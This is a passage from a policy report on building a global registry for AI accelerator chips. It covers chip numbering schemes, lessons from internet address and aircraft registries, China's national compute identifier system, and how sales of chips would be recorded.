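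When technicians rebuild a server, the chips keep their identifiers but change places. The nvidia-smi tool can report the chassis serial number and the slot and tray where each GPU sits, and the registry should treat these as part of the chip's address. The switches that link GPUs inside Nvidia's larger systems can produce their own attestation reports, which may provide signed evidence of how the chips are connected. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional field for identifiers of the GPUs attached to a switch. If a report includes those identifiers, a registry could check whether eight chips that an operator declared as one server were connected to each other.

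### The manufacturer's first entry

The manufacturer should file a chip's entry after final testing and before shipping, while the chip, its label and its certificate are still together. Before filing, it should run the challenge-and-response check itself to confirm that the certificate belongs to the chip with that label. If factory staff swapped two labels and nobody noticed, both chips would have the wrong serial number in the register, and a later buyer might get the blame.

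For an H100, the entry could look like this:

| Field | What the manufacturer enters | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Register number | The next number from the block that the registry issued | Never |
| Manufacturer | Nvidia | Never |
| Model and part numbers | H100, with the part numbers of the GPU and board | When a repairer fits a different board |
| Board serial number | The number on the printed label | When a repairer fits a different board |
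| Electronic identifiers | The UUID and the 64-bit device identifier | Never |
| Identity certificate | The certificate containing the chip's public key | Never, though Nvidia can revoke it |
| Package | One die, 80 gigabytes of memory | Only to correct a mistake |
| Performance | Total processing performance of about 15,800 | Only if officials change the formula |
| Production | Date and place of final assembly | Never |
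| Fingerprint | A reference to the separate fingerprint file, if there is one | When an inspector measures the chip again |
| Replacement for | The register number of a chip returned under warranty, or blank | Never |
| Holder and location | Nvidia and the address of the warehouse | At every sale or move |
| Status | In stock | When someone installs, stores, loses or destroys the chip |

Much of this already exists in electronic form. The sample Redfish records in Nvidia's guide contain the vendor, model, part number, serial number and production date, so the company could probably fill in those fields automatically. The entry should never include the private key, which the registry doesn't need.

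The fingerprint file needs stricter protection than the rest of the entry. An owner who obtained the seeds could run the test program on the chip in advance, save the answers and then move the chip. The registry should therefore keep the seeds on a separate system, where most of its own staff cannot see them.

Other manufacturers would fill in as many of the same fields as they can. The keys and certificates described here are Nvidia's, so the registry should ask companies such as Huawei and Google what their chips have before writing rules that depend on a particular design. If a chip has no key, the manufacturer should leave the certificate field blank so that inspectors know to check that chip in person.

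## Issuing identifiers through two levels of registry

The first field in a chip's entry is its register number. A central registry can give each institution below it a block of numbers and let the institution number its own chips. This is easier than issuing numbers one at a time, because companies make millions of accelerators a year and every factory would have to contact the registry about every chip. No two chips will share a number as long as the blocks don't overlap and no institution uses a number twice. Internet registries have allocated addresses this way since the 1990s, and China's compute identifiers are also issued through a hierarchy of nodes.

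### How internet addresses reach a network

A machine needs an address to receive data over the internet. Under version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), an address has 32 binary digits, which allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is at the top of the system for issuing them. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) describes IANA as a role rather than an organisation, and a non-profit body called ICANN performs that role.

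IANA gives large blocks of addresses to five regional registries: ARIN for North America, RIPE NCC for Europe and the Middle East, APNIC for Asia and the Pacific, LACNIC for Latin America and AFRINIC for Africa. A standard IPv4 block contains 2^24 addresses, or about 16.8 million. The regional registries divide their blocks among local registries, which are mostly internet service providers. *A Primer on IPv4 Scarcity* (Richter, Allman and colleagues, 2015) explains that an allocation reserves addresses for later use, while an assignment puts some of them to use on a particular network.

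In the early years, Jon Postel handled every request himself. Addresses came in blocks of only three sizes (256, 65,536 and 16.8 million), so an organisation that needed 300 addresses received 65,536. By 1981 organisations had registered 43 of the largest blocks, which held far more addresses than the machines then connected could use.

In *Guidelines for Management of IP Address Space*, Gerich (1992) set out a plan to devolve the issuing of addresses to regional registries. Gerich argued that registries in different parts of the world could serve people better in their own languages and customs, and that growing demand called for a more systematic method. Each region would have a single registry, to keep distribution efficient and fair. Europe's first block had room for 131,072 small networks of 256 addresses each. A European organisation that expected to need 1,500 addresses within two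 years would receive eight consecutive networks, or 2,048 addresses.

Consecutive numbers also save space in routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, because a router can store one entry for a whole block. This saving is irrelevant to chips, since nobody uses a register number to find a path to a chip. The argument about language and local knowledge still applies, because a Malaysian official is better placed than a clerk in Geneva to ask a Johor data centre why 200 chips are missing.

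### What scarcity did to the system

IANA handed out its last five large blocks of IPv4 addresses in February 2011. According to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), it now has 768 addresses, which it cannot divide equally among the five regional registries. Those registries had just under 4 million addresses left at the end of 2025, compared with 3.69 billion already allocated.

Networks that need more addresses therefore buy them from each other. In 2025 the registries recorded 5,619 transfers covering 33.4 million addresses. *What happened to IP Addresses in 2024?* (Huston, 2025) reports that the price doubled during 2021 and had since fallen 35 per cent from its peak. By late 2025 an address cost about $22 on average, according to CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis*. Operators also make many devices share one address. APNIC estimates that 30 billion devices use about 3 billion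 public addresses this way, so an address no longer reliably identifies one device.

Once addresses were worth money, their holders had reason to challenge registry decisions in court. AFRINIC allocated 6.2 million addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in Seychelles, and later tried to take them back, alleging that the company had broken its agreement. At $22 each, the addresses would be worth about $136 million. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa’s 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses*, an opinion article critical of the company, describes the lawsuits that followed and the freezing of AFRINIC's bank accounts. Cloud Innovation disputes AFRINIC's version of events. Otieno (2026), writing on AFRINIC's behalf in *Who manages the infrastructure powering Africa’s digital future?*, reports that the litigation left the registry without a functioning board for several years, until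 its members elected a new one in September 2025.

Chip numbers need never become scarce, because a designer can add digits. The internet's engineers did this with IPv6, making addresses 128 binary digits long. *The Multifractal IP Address Structure* (Misa, Durairajan and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2006, IANA gave each regional registry one very large IPv6 block with spare room around it.

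A lawsuit, for example over a refusal to register a shipment, could stop a regional chip registry from operating. The central registry should therefore keep an up-to-date copy of every lower registry's records and have the legal power to take over. Gerich's plan similarly had the central registry serve any region that had no registry of its own.

### Numbers for aircraft, network cards and phones

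An accelerator is a physical object, so schemes that number objects are a closer model for it. Every aircraft with a modern transponder broadcasts a 24-bit address. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has 16,777,214 of these addresses to allocate. It gives each state a block, and the state assigns addresses to the aircraft on its own register. ICAO's *Allocation of 24-bit Aircraft Addresses* (2020) lists five block sizes, from 1,024 to 1,048,576 addresses. The first few bits of an address show which state issued it.

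When an owner moves an aircraft to another country's register, that country assigns a new address and the old one becomes available again, according to Bolt Flight's *24-bit aircraft address*. A country can ask for more addresses once 75 per cent of its block of addresses is in use. Some countries with small blocks have run short. Collision avoidance and emergency location depend on aircraft addresses, so wrong ones can be dangerous. CAAB (2024), Bangladesh's civil aviation authority, reviewed new ICAO text under which each country should manage its block so that it can keep assigning addresses properly.

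For network cards and phones, the blocks go to manufacturers. A network card has an address of 48 binary digits, and the engineering association IEEE sells the prefixes to manufacturers. A standard prefix uses half of the digits, leaving the manufacturer 16.8 million addresses. Software can override the address printed on the card. Two cards with the same address cause trouble only if they are on the same local network.

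A phone's 15-digit identity number, the IMEI, consists of an eight-digit model code, a six-digit serial number and a check digit. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, allocates the model codes, each covering a million phones. Mobile operators can read the number and refuse service to a stolen phone. But a blocked phone can still take photographs and connect to Wi-Fi, and thieves sometimes copy another phone's number onto it.

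| Item | Length of number | Who receives blocks | Numbers in a block | New number when sold abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24 binary digits | States | 1,024 to 1,048,576 | Yes |
| Network card | 48 binary digits | Manufacturers | Up to 16.8 million | No |
| Phone | 15 decimal digits | Manufacturers, for each model | 1 million | No |

### A numbering scheme for accelerators

A register number for accelerators could have 15 decimal digits, like a phone's IMEI. Three digits would identify the maker, four the product, and seven the individual chip, with a check digit at the end. That allows 1,000 makers, 10,000 product blocks for each maker and 10 million chips in each block. A maker that sold more than 10 million of one product would take a second block.

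Suppose the registry gives Nvidia the prefix 017. Numbering one H100 would then go as follows:

1. Nvidia sends the registry the specifications of the H100, including its total processing performance. The registry opens product block 0042 for it.
2. After final testing, Nvidia assigns the next serial number in the block, 0031856, to a chip.
3. Nvidia's software calculates the check digit. Starting from the right of 01700420031856, it doubles every second digit and, if the result has two digits, adds them together. It then adds up all the digits, which gives 41. The check digit brings the total to the next multiple of ten, so it is 9.
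4. Nvidia prints 017-0042-0031856-9 on the label, stores it electronically on the board and files the entry together with the chip's identity certificate.

The check digit catches any single mistyped digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits, which would help a customs officer copying numbers from a crate. It does not prevent forgery, because anyone can calculate a valid check digit. The private key inside the chip is still the only identifier that is hard to copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves open whether each chip's identifier should be digital or physical. It may as well have both, since inspectors can read a physical identifier when the chip is switched off.

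The number should not include an owner, a country or a performance figure, because the owner and country can change and officials may revise the figure. The register can store all three.

Serial numbers issued in order would reveal how many chips a company makes. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from serial numbers. By the same method, if a rival sees nine H100s at random and the highest serial number is 31,856, its best estimate of the total is 31,856 × (1 + 1/9) − 1, or about 35,400. Nvidia could avoid this by assigning the numbers within each block at random and telling the registry in confidence how many it had used.

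Before opening another block of numbers for the same product, the registry should make the maker account for the last one, including numbers assigned to failed or scrapped chips. Richter and colleagues describe a similar rule that regional internet registries used to have. A service provider had to show that it had used enough of its existing addresses before it could get more.

### Blocks by maker or by country

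Giving the blocks of identifiers to chipmakers suits the industry because a registry is easier to enforce when there are few producers. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at scales below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Each chip would have its number before it left the factory and keep it through every sale.

The main objection is political, as it is with relying on Nvidia's certificates. Huawei might refuse a prefix from a registry it saw as American. Makers also know little about what happens to their chips after the first sale, and a maker could go out of business.

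Assigning blocks of numbers by country would give every government a role, and each number would show which government was responsible. This works for aircraft partly because each aircraft already has a state of registry. Accelerators usually leave the country of manufacture soon after production, so most would need a second number within months and perhaps a third when resold. A smuggler could cancel a chip's number in one country and never apply for one in the next. If the first country then reused the old number, as happens with aircraft, an inspector might mistake a new chip for the missing one.

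The sensible compromise is for makers to assign the numbers and countries to keep the records. A chip sold from Singapore to Malaysia would keep its number while Singapore's registry transferred the entry to Malaysia's. Singapore would leave its entry open until Malaysia confirmed the chip had arrived. Keeping records by country also leaves each government in charge of information about companies on its territory, which may make the scheme easier to accept.

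National registries would still need some numbers for chips whose makers could not or would not take part. One reserved prefix would be enough, because dividing its 10,000 product blocks among 200 countries would give each country 50 blocks, or 500 million numbers.

Chips sold before the register opened could also be given numbers, using the makers' sales records. The internet's experience with early address allocations is discouraging. According to Richter and colleagues, in February 2015 networks were using (that is, announcing to other networks) over 90 per cent of the addresses that the regional registries had allocated, but only about half of those allocated before the registries existed. The early holders do not have to follow the registries' current policies. A law creating a chip register should therefore explicitly put duties on existing owners, instead of relying on an agreement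 that they would sign when buying new chips.

### Where the comparison with the internet breaks down

Address registration works largely because networks need each other's cooperation to exchange data, whereas a chip can compute alone. Duplicate addresses, for instance, tend to be noticed, because when two networks announce the same public addresses, some of the traffic goes to the wrong one, customers complain and engineers can see both announcements. Two chips with the same register number would both run normally, even in the same building. The registry would learn of the duplicate only if someone reported or inspected both chips, and a smuggler would leave one unreported.

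Other networks can also refuse traffic for an address whose holder has no right to it. AFRINIC and the other regional registries support this with a system of signed certificates, which ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* lists among AFRINIC's services. Holders use it to state which network may announce their addresses, and other operators can reject conflicting announcements, though they don't have to. Housley and colleagues put routing outside the registry system's scope, so even here the registry relies on thousands of operators who find its records useful. An accelerator, by contrast, can run without anyone else's permission because the only network it has to join is the one inside its owner's cluster.

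IP addresses can be sold without moving anything physical. The registry changes the holder's name, and the new holder announces the addresses. Chips are shipped first, and someone is supposed to update the register afterwards, but the chips work for the buyer even if nobody does.

Revoking a number is hard even on the internet, as AFRINIC found, but a network that loses its registration risks losing traffic if other networks stop accepting its route announcements. A chip would keep running at full speed after a registry cancelled its number, unless it was designed to need a valid licence to do so.

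In a reader's comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld similarly notes that domain names depend on a single root directory that everyone needs. He sees no equivalent for AI models, which people can copy and run independently. He mentions the supply of computing power as a possible chokepoint, but doubts it would be tight enough to stop people finding ways round it.

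### How often address records match real locations

Even with these advantages, address records contain errors. In *WHEREIS*, Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser (2026) measured how often the recorded region was right. For each block of addresses, they compared the regions of the issuing registry and the holder's postal address with the region where the machines seemed to be.

They located the machines by timing signals. Computers at 20 points around the world contacted an address in the block, and the fastest reply showed the farthest the machine could be from the computer that received it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the machine is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In a test on 91 servers, the method placed 12 outside the registry's region and was right about all 12.

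In October 2024 they classified 62,084 IPv4 blocks. For 98.2 per cent, the registry, the holder and the machines were all in the same region. For another 1.5 per cent, the machines were in the region of either the registry or the holder. The machines in the remaining 204 blocks, or 0.3 per cent, were in neither region.

AFRINIC's records were the least consistent, with 92.2 per cent fully matching. Beverly and colleagues later checked every AFRINIC block they could and sent its staff a sample of 106 that seemed to be outside both regions. The staff already knew that 77 of these broke AFRINIC's rules, accepted 19, and were unsure about ten. The regional registries have different rules about use abroad, so a mismatch does not always break them. ARIN, for instance, said that its policy was not broken by mismatches such as that of a hosting company that used its addresses in a Tokyo data centre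 for a customer in Estonia.

The 98.2 per cent figure overstates the accuracy of the records, because Beverly and colleagues counted a block as consistent whenever their timings could not rule it out. A commercial company repeated the work with more than 800 servers, many of them closer to the machines. Among about 82,000 blocks that both systems measured, it found 777 in neither region, or nearly 1 per cent, and the original system had missed about three-quarters of them. The study also had to leave out blocks where nothing answered, which is where a hidden accelerator would be.

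For export control, regions are also much too large. Malaysia, Singapore and China are all in APNIC's region, so this test would count a machine registered in Malaysia but running in China as correctly located. A chip register that checked location only by region could miss most of the smuggling that BIS worries about.

The study shows what happens when a registry checks applicants carefully but does not routinely monitor them afterwards. An employee of one regional registry told Beverly and colleagues that it had no regular procedure for checking compliance after allocation and investigated only when someone complained. When the researchers wrote to 16 network contacts about apparent errors, none had replied when the paper went to press. A chip register run this way would probably do worse, because many address holders at least want other engineers to be able to contact them.

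### What could take the place of routing

Registration would matter as much for chips as it does for addresses only if somebody refused something to the owners of unregistered chips. Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to the other networks in the address system. A cloud marketplace such as vast.ai could require a register number and test the chip's key before listing a machine, and large customers could do the same before uploading their data. Owners who wanted rental income would then have a good reason to register. These checks would not give the same reason to a company that trained its own models on its own chips, or to a provider whose customers chose not to check.

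Manufacturers could refuse to support unregistered chips. A data-centre operator that has spent tens of millions of dollars on accelerators wants warranty repairs, spare parts and help from engineers, and Nvidia could ask for the register number before providing them. It could also revoke the identity certificates of unregistered chips, which would then fail the checks that customers of confidential computing rely on. This would probably work well on ordinary businesses, but smugglers' customers have less to lose because they may already get repairs from independent workshops.

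Firmware and drivers also give the maker some influence. Nvidia could release updates only for registered chips, so owners of unregistered ones would gradually lose security fixes and support for new software. But an unregistered chip would keep working on its old firmware, and a group that wants to train one model may need it for only a few months. Someone with a registered chip could also share the update files, unless the maker tied each update to a particular chip. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a much stronger measure, licences that expire after a set amount of computation, but this depends on the hardware's design.

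Electricity companies could require large sites to register before connecting them to the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the threshold at more than one megawatt of consumption. The 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord would exceed that, as the chips alone are rated at 2.3 megawatts. But a site with 100 H100s needs only about 130 kilowatts before cooling, which would not be unusual for a small factory. Grid rules would also miss sites that generate their own power, and they would not show whether the chips inside a registered building are themselves registered.

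| Possible refusal | Owners it would affect most | Owners it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse to list or rent the chip | Those who want rental income | Those who use their own chips |
| The maker refuses repairs and certificates | Businesses with large, expensive clusters | Those who use independent repairers |
| The maker refuses firmware updates | Those who need new software or security fixes | Those who can manage with old versions |
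| The electricity company refuses a connection | New sites above a megawatt | Small sites and those with generators |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects "ecosystem enforcement leverage" of this general kind, together with audits and monitoring of use, to make a chip registry workable. That seems right for companies that want to keep doing business openly, but someone running smuggled chips for private use at a small site could avoid all four refusals.

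The main obstacle for someone trying to evade a register with unregistered chips is getting enough of them. Rahman argues that this would take large-scale smuggling or fabrication, especially if the chips were spread over many sites, because a scattered cluster is less efficient and so needs more chips. Secret fabrication is unlikely for the reasons Sastry and colleagues give. Smuggling is more plausible, since even CNAS's lowest estimate for 2024 was 10,000 chips.

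## China's national system of compute identifiers

China already runs a central registry with other registries below it. By the end of September 2026, its national platform had issued 11.98 million compute identifiers, according to World Journal's *Compute Internet Conference Opens in Wuhan* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) created the identifiers to help customers find computing capacity to rent. Each identifier names a resource on offer, which can be much larger or smaller than a single chip.

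### A directory of "public" computing

MIIT announced the system in mid-2025 in its *Action Plan for the Interconnection of Computing Power*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, led its design. CAICT's *Research Report on the Architecture of the Internet of Compute* (2026) puts the number of computing providers in China at more than 7,000. Their hardware and software interfaces differ, so customers struggle to find machines in the right place at the right price. Provinces had built platforms to share work among local data centres, and the state telecoms companies had built others for their own networks, but these platforms were largely separate.

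Under the action plan, China was to have a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules by 2026. National, regional and industry platforms would be running, with the leading providers' public computing resources connected to them. By 2028, common standards should link nearly all of China's public computing, so that software can find free capacity in real time and use it on demand. Some of the rules will probably arrive late. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025) describes a draft under which China would write or revise more than 50 computing standards by 2027, including some on interconnection.

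The plan covers only "public" computing resources but does not define the term. "Public" most likely means offered to outside customers, in which case a company that trains its own models on its own cluster has nothing to register. It probably does not mean state-owned, since the plan expects cloud companies to take part alongside the state telecoms operators.

In *Raising the Efficiency and Service Level of China's Public Computing Power* (2025), MIIT says it wants customers to find, call up and use computing power as easily as water or electricity. Neither document proposes to track who owns chips or to supervise large training runs. The action plan encourages such runs. It calls for companies to combine different makes of chip in clusters of up to 100,000 chips, so they can train models with as many as ten trillion parameters.

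### Who runs the nodes

MIIT calls its hierarchy "1+M+N", meaning one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. The *Construction Plan for National Computing Interconnection Nodes*, which Shanghai's government published with a notice in March 2026, gives each regional node six systems:

- a service centre, where providers and customers register and trade
- an identifier management system, which issues and looks up identifiers
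- an aggregation system, which connects to the providers' machines
- a selection system, which finds suitable machines and network routes
- a monitoring system
- a security system

Local officials recruit companies to build the service centre and the aggregation and selection systems, which serve the market. The local communications administration, a branch of MIIT, builds the identifier and monitoring systems itself, because the plan treats these as regulation. Companies build the industry nodes, connect them to a regional node and accept local supervision. Industry nodes have no identifier management system of their own.

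Two Shanghai agencies explained who could apply in their *Notice on Building Industry Nodes for National Computing Interconnection* (2026). The organisation building a node needs registered capital of at least 50 million yuan, and its operator needs a telecoms licence unless the operator is a public institution. Each industry can normally propose one node. All nodes obtain their unique codes through the national node.

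A dispute like AFRINIC's is less likely to paralyse this system because a ministry branch, rather than a membership body with its own board, controls each regional node's identifiers. An international registry could not copy this arrangement, since no ministry has authority over all states.

Much of the lower level was still under construction in late 2026. MIIT had approved 17 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities to build regional nodes (Sun 2026, *Our Province Selected as a Regional Node for National Computing Interconnection*). Hebei's node opened in September and Hubei's in November. More than 400 companies in 245 consortia applied for the industry nodes, and MIIT chose 38 (Zhu and Li 2026, *List of Industry Nodes for National Computing Interconnection Announced*). One chosen consortium, from the power industry and led by China Southern Power Grid, expects to finish its node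 in 2027.

### From registration to a customer's job

Suppose a company in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei, wants to rent out servers containing Huawei accelerators. Under the construction plan, it would go through these steps:

1. The company registers at the Hubei node's service centre, which checks who it is.
2. The identifier management system turns the registration details into a unique code that follows the national standard.
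3. The Hubei node files the code with the national node and adds it to the regional library of identifiers. The company's servers are now on the market.
4. The aggregation system connects to the company's own systems through a standard interface. Software called an identifier gateway supplies information about the servers while they run.
5. A customer tells the service centre what it needs. The node searches for servers and network routes that fit.
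6. A dispatch company, which also has to register with the node, sends the customer's job to the servers. The data can travel over a dedicated line.
7. The monitoring system collects information on the servers, the platform, the dispatch and the application, and the node reports it to the national node.

The national node keeps much closer control over identifiers than IANA does over internet addresses. IANA gives blocks of addresses to regional registries and lets them distribute the addresses, whereas China's regional nodes file every identifier with the national node. If a regional node failed, the national node would still have a list of the identifiers the regional node had registered.

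Dispatch usually means sending a whole job to one suitable site. CAICT's report says that training a single model across several sites is still limited to short-distance trials, because the sites have to exchange a lot of data with very little delay. The registered machines therefore do not work as a single national cluster.

Judging by the report's figures, the system had dispatched little work by the end of 2025 compared with the capacity available. Trial networks run by the three state telecoms companies had connected more than 60 outside providers, with a total capacity of over 60 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). They had delivered just over 16 million card-hours, a card-hour being one accelerator working for one hour. If all that capacity came from H100s, there would be about 61,000 of them, and they could have done this work in 11 days. Slower chips would mean more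 cards for the same capacity, so the same number of card-hours would have taken even less time.

### What an identifier contains

The action plan calls for a single code covering a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. CAICT's report adds the scale of the resource and the kind of service it provides. For the Wuhan company, the details might look like this:

| Field | Example |
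|---|---|
| Owner | The company's name |
| Industry | Cloud services |
| Location | Wuhan, Hubei |
| Type | AI computing, as opposed to general computing or supercomputing |
| Specification and scale | Model and number of accelerators, processors and memory |
| Service | AI training |

Besides physical machines, the action plan calls for identifiers for virtual machines, containers (software packages that share a machine with others) and the programming interfaces that customers use to access a service. The Wuhan company could therefore have one identifier for a large pool of servers and another for a small part of one server.

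The format can also point to individual chips. CAICT describes a "computing path" that uses IP addresses, software identifiers and hardware addresses to lead from a city to part of a cloud provider's network, then to a server and finally to a chip. This path finds a chip by its position. If an engineer replaced the chip with another of the same model, the path could lead to the replacement without anyone noticing, unless it included a number fixed in the chip itself. That would be a problem for an inspector looking for a particular chip, but not for a customer, because the replacement does the same work.

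The code also contains the owner and location, which would be awkward in a permanent chip number because both can change. This matters less in a directory of services. If the Wuhan company sells its servers, its old offer ends anyway, and the new owner can register another.

Free capacity changes from minute to minute, so the information linked to an identifier has to be current as well as correct. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Design of a Computing Resource Identifier System for Internet of Computing* how the system collects identifiers, validates them as conditions change, looks them up and authenticates identities. They conclude that the system describes and locates resources better than existing identifiers do. Seven of the eight researchers work at CAICT, so this is largely the designers' own assessment.

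### A lookup modelled on the domain name system

The lookup borrows from the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. DNS spreads this work over several levels of servers. A local server that does not have the answer sends a query to a root server, which refers it to the servers for .org, and those refer it to the server for example.org. The local server then stores the answer for later queries.

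*Research on DNS-like Resolution and Query Based on Computing Resource Identifier* (Wang, He et al., 2026) proposes a three-level version of DNS for compute, with root nodes at the top and regional nodes below. Its queries are more complicated than those of DNS because a customer for computing has only requirements, such as 64 AI chips near Wuhan for two days, whereas someone typing a web address already has the name. According to CAICT's report, the platform converts these requirements into identifiers and returns a list of matching resources.

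Wang and colleagues tested the lookup on an experimental optical-fibre network and with large numbers of identifiers. The regional nodes answered with little delay, and the root nodes resolved a high proportion of queries. They concluded that the method could support a large system of scattered resources. This is encouraging for a marketplace, because a slow directory would drive customers away. The test did not show whether the register is accurate, since a fast lookup can still return a false entry.

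### How much capacity has joined

The platform grew quickly in 2026. The figures for registered capacity come from CAICT and World Journal, and the national totals from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and World Journal:

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 1.02 million | 11.98 million |
| Registered capacity | 117 EFLOPS | 362 EFLOPS |
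| AI computing in all of China | 1,590 EFLOPS | 2,592 EFLOPS |
| Registered capacity as a share of the national total | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |

The shares are rough, and probably too high because the platform also accepts general-purpose computers and supercomputers, while the national totals include only AI computing. If the registered capacity refers to 16-bit arithmetic, 362 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 366,000 H100s.

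The number of identifiers is a poor estimate of the number of chips. It rose almost twelvefold in nine months, while the total computing capacity of the identified resources only tripled. In September 2026 the average identifier represented about 30 trillion operations per second, or 3 per cent of an H100. Many identifiers must therefore refer to ordinary processors, virtual machines or other small resources. The count may also include some resources twice, since CAICT's December figure combined "all" identifiers with "available" ones.

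By December 2025 the platform had connected 136 providers, less than 2 per cent of the 7,000 or more in China. These providers had about 7 per cent of the capacity, so they were presumably larger than average.

A separate platform under the National Data Administration covers far more computing than MIIT's. Wang Yunshan (2026) reported in July, in *1.4 Million PFLOPS of AI Computing Connected to the National Trial Platform*, that 1,400 of the country's 2,400 EFLOPS of AI computing were connected to it. By late August the platform was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS, and more than 20 organisations that dispatch computing jobs were using it, according to TMTPost's *National Integrated Computing Network Speeds Up*. Chinese officials can therefore monitor a good deal of computing that has no identifier on MIIT's platform. The two platforms' totals cannot be added together, because some data centres have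 probably joined both.

### The census of computing centres

MIIT also takes a census of computing centres with more than 100 standard racks. The action plan sets no such minimum for identifiers. On 6 January 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025) passed on the ministry's instructions for the 2024 census. Companies had to register each centre separately through an online system, and the commission wanted the entries by 13 January.

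A standard rack in the census is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold of 100 standard racks is 250 kilowatts, a quarter of the one-megawatt threshold in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Before cooling, 250 kilowatts would power about 24 eight-chip H100 servers, or 190 chips. Each of these servers draws as much power as four standard racks, so a company could fit 190 H100s into far fewer than 100 cabinets. Officials therefore need to count racks by power.

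The notice told companies to update the "indicator information" for each centre, without listing the indicators. It did not ask for chip serial numbers or customer names. It also did not limit the census to public computing, so a company's private data centre should be included if it is large enough.

MIIT has since been replacing these forms with automatic reporting. A January 2026 notice set the goal of automatically monitoring computing resources in all 31 provinces of mainland China and at the most important companies by the end of the year (Li Wanchenxi, 2026). *China Achieves Integrated Monitoring of Computing Power* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by September the platform behind the census had connected to the platforms of all 31 provinces. Zhou acknowledges that China had lacked clear figures for its computing resources and that monitoring had lagged behind events. The new connections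 should provide more up-to-date totals, but the totals will still be wrong if a data centre gives its province false figures.

### Why providers join, and who stays out

Providers have a commercial reason to get an identifier, because it helps customers find them and an unregistered server cannot receive jobs through the platform. In this respect compute identifiers are more like internet addresses than serial numbers on chips. Officials can use this incentive to get companies to report their resources. Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration (2026), for example, invited companies to apply to supply computing through the city's platforms. Joining was voluntary, but companies that joined had to connect their machines, report the type and scale of their resources, and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year.

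The market also helps to expose companies that register more accelerators than they have. If the Wuhan company registered 1,000 accelerators but had only 600, large jobs would run slowly or fail, and customers would complain. If it had 1,000 but registered only 600, nobody would notice, because customers wouldn't expect the other 400. Exaggeration is the more serious problem for a marketplace, but hidden accelerators are more serious for verifying a treaty or enforcing export controls, and the identifier system gives the company no reason to reveal them.

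The largest omission is probably the private clusters of companies that train their own models. These companies do not need a directory to find their own machines, and many would rather keep their capacity secret from competitors. A directory of China's public computing would also omit machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as those ByteDance rents at Glomfjord.

MIIT could turn the system into something closer to a chip register, since it already has codes, regional nodes and standard interfaces to thousands of machines. The ministry would have to require private clusters to join and tie each entry to the permanent identifiers of the chips behind it. Foreign governments would also need access to the entries before they could rely on them, and China has had no reason to offer that access for a domestic marketplace.

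In the meantime, the census is probably more useful for finding large AI clusters, even though it has no entries for individual services. Officials could also compare the census with the identifiers. If a centre reported 2,000 standard racks, or five megawatts, but its identifiers accounted for only one megawatt of equipment, they could ask what the rest was for. It might be a private AI cluster, or web servers and empty racks, so someone would still have to visit.

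## Recording sales, rentals and losses

A chip's entry can go out of date within a week of the maker filing it. In China's marketplace, a customer will complain if a listed server is gone. But when one company sells chips to another outside such a marketplace, the register can go on naming the old holder without anyone noticing. The registry therefore has to collect reports from both the buyer and the seller in every sale and compare them.

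### How a sale changes the register

Before its first purchase, a company would open an account with the registry, which would check its identity once instead of repeating the check at each sale. The company would also declare its beneficial owners, the people who control it behind any shell company. A sale would then go through these steps:

1. When the seller ships the chips, it enters their identifiers and the buyer's account. The registry marks the chips as in transit but leaves them in the seller's name.
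2. The buyer compares the delivery with the seller's list and confirms the chips it has received, within about seven days.
3. The registry changes the holder and location, and keeps the old ones in the entry's history.
4. If the buyer confirms only some of the chips, the rest stay in the seller's name and the registry asks both companies why.

The buyer's confirmation is essential because without it, a seller could hide chips by claiming to have sold them to a company that knew nothing about the sale. A buyer can also prove that it has a chip by having the chip sign a challenge with its private key, whereas a seller cannot prove that it no longer has one. The seller's report is still useful because it exposes mistakes and makes the seller liable if it is false.

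Resellers are a weak point because they would confirm deliveries from the labels. They cannot reasonably unpack and switch on every chip in a sealed server, so the first company to install the chips would do the electronic check. A box with the right label and the wrong contents could therefore pass through two or three resellers before anyone noticed.

Even with a seven-day limit, many chips would be between holders at any moment. If makers shipped five million accelerators a year and companies sold each one three times before installing it, about 290,000 chips would be waiting for confirmation in a typical week. The seller should therefore report when it ships the chips, not after the sale is complete.

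Sellers should also list any chips they sell as part of something larger. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips, worth $1.7 million, were bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts, so an invoice for "laboratory equipment" could have covered them without naming them.

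### Why inspectors need a directory of owners

Inspectors also need up-to-date ownership records to check what chips have been used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to catch developers who break rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that accounted for them.

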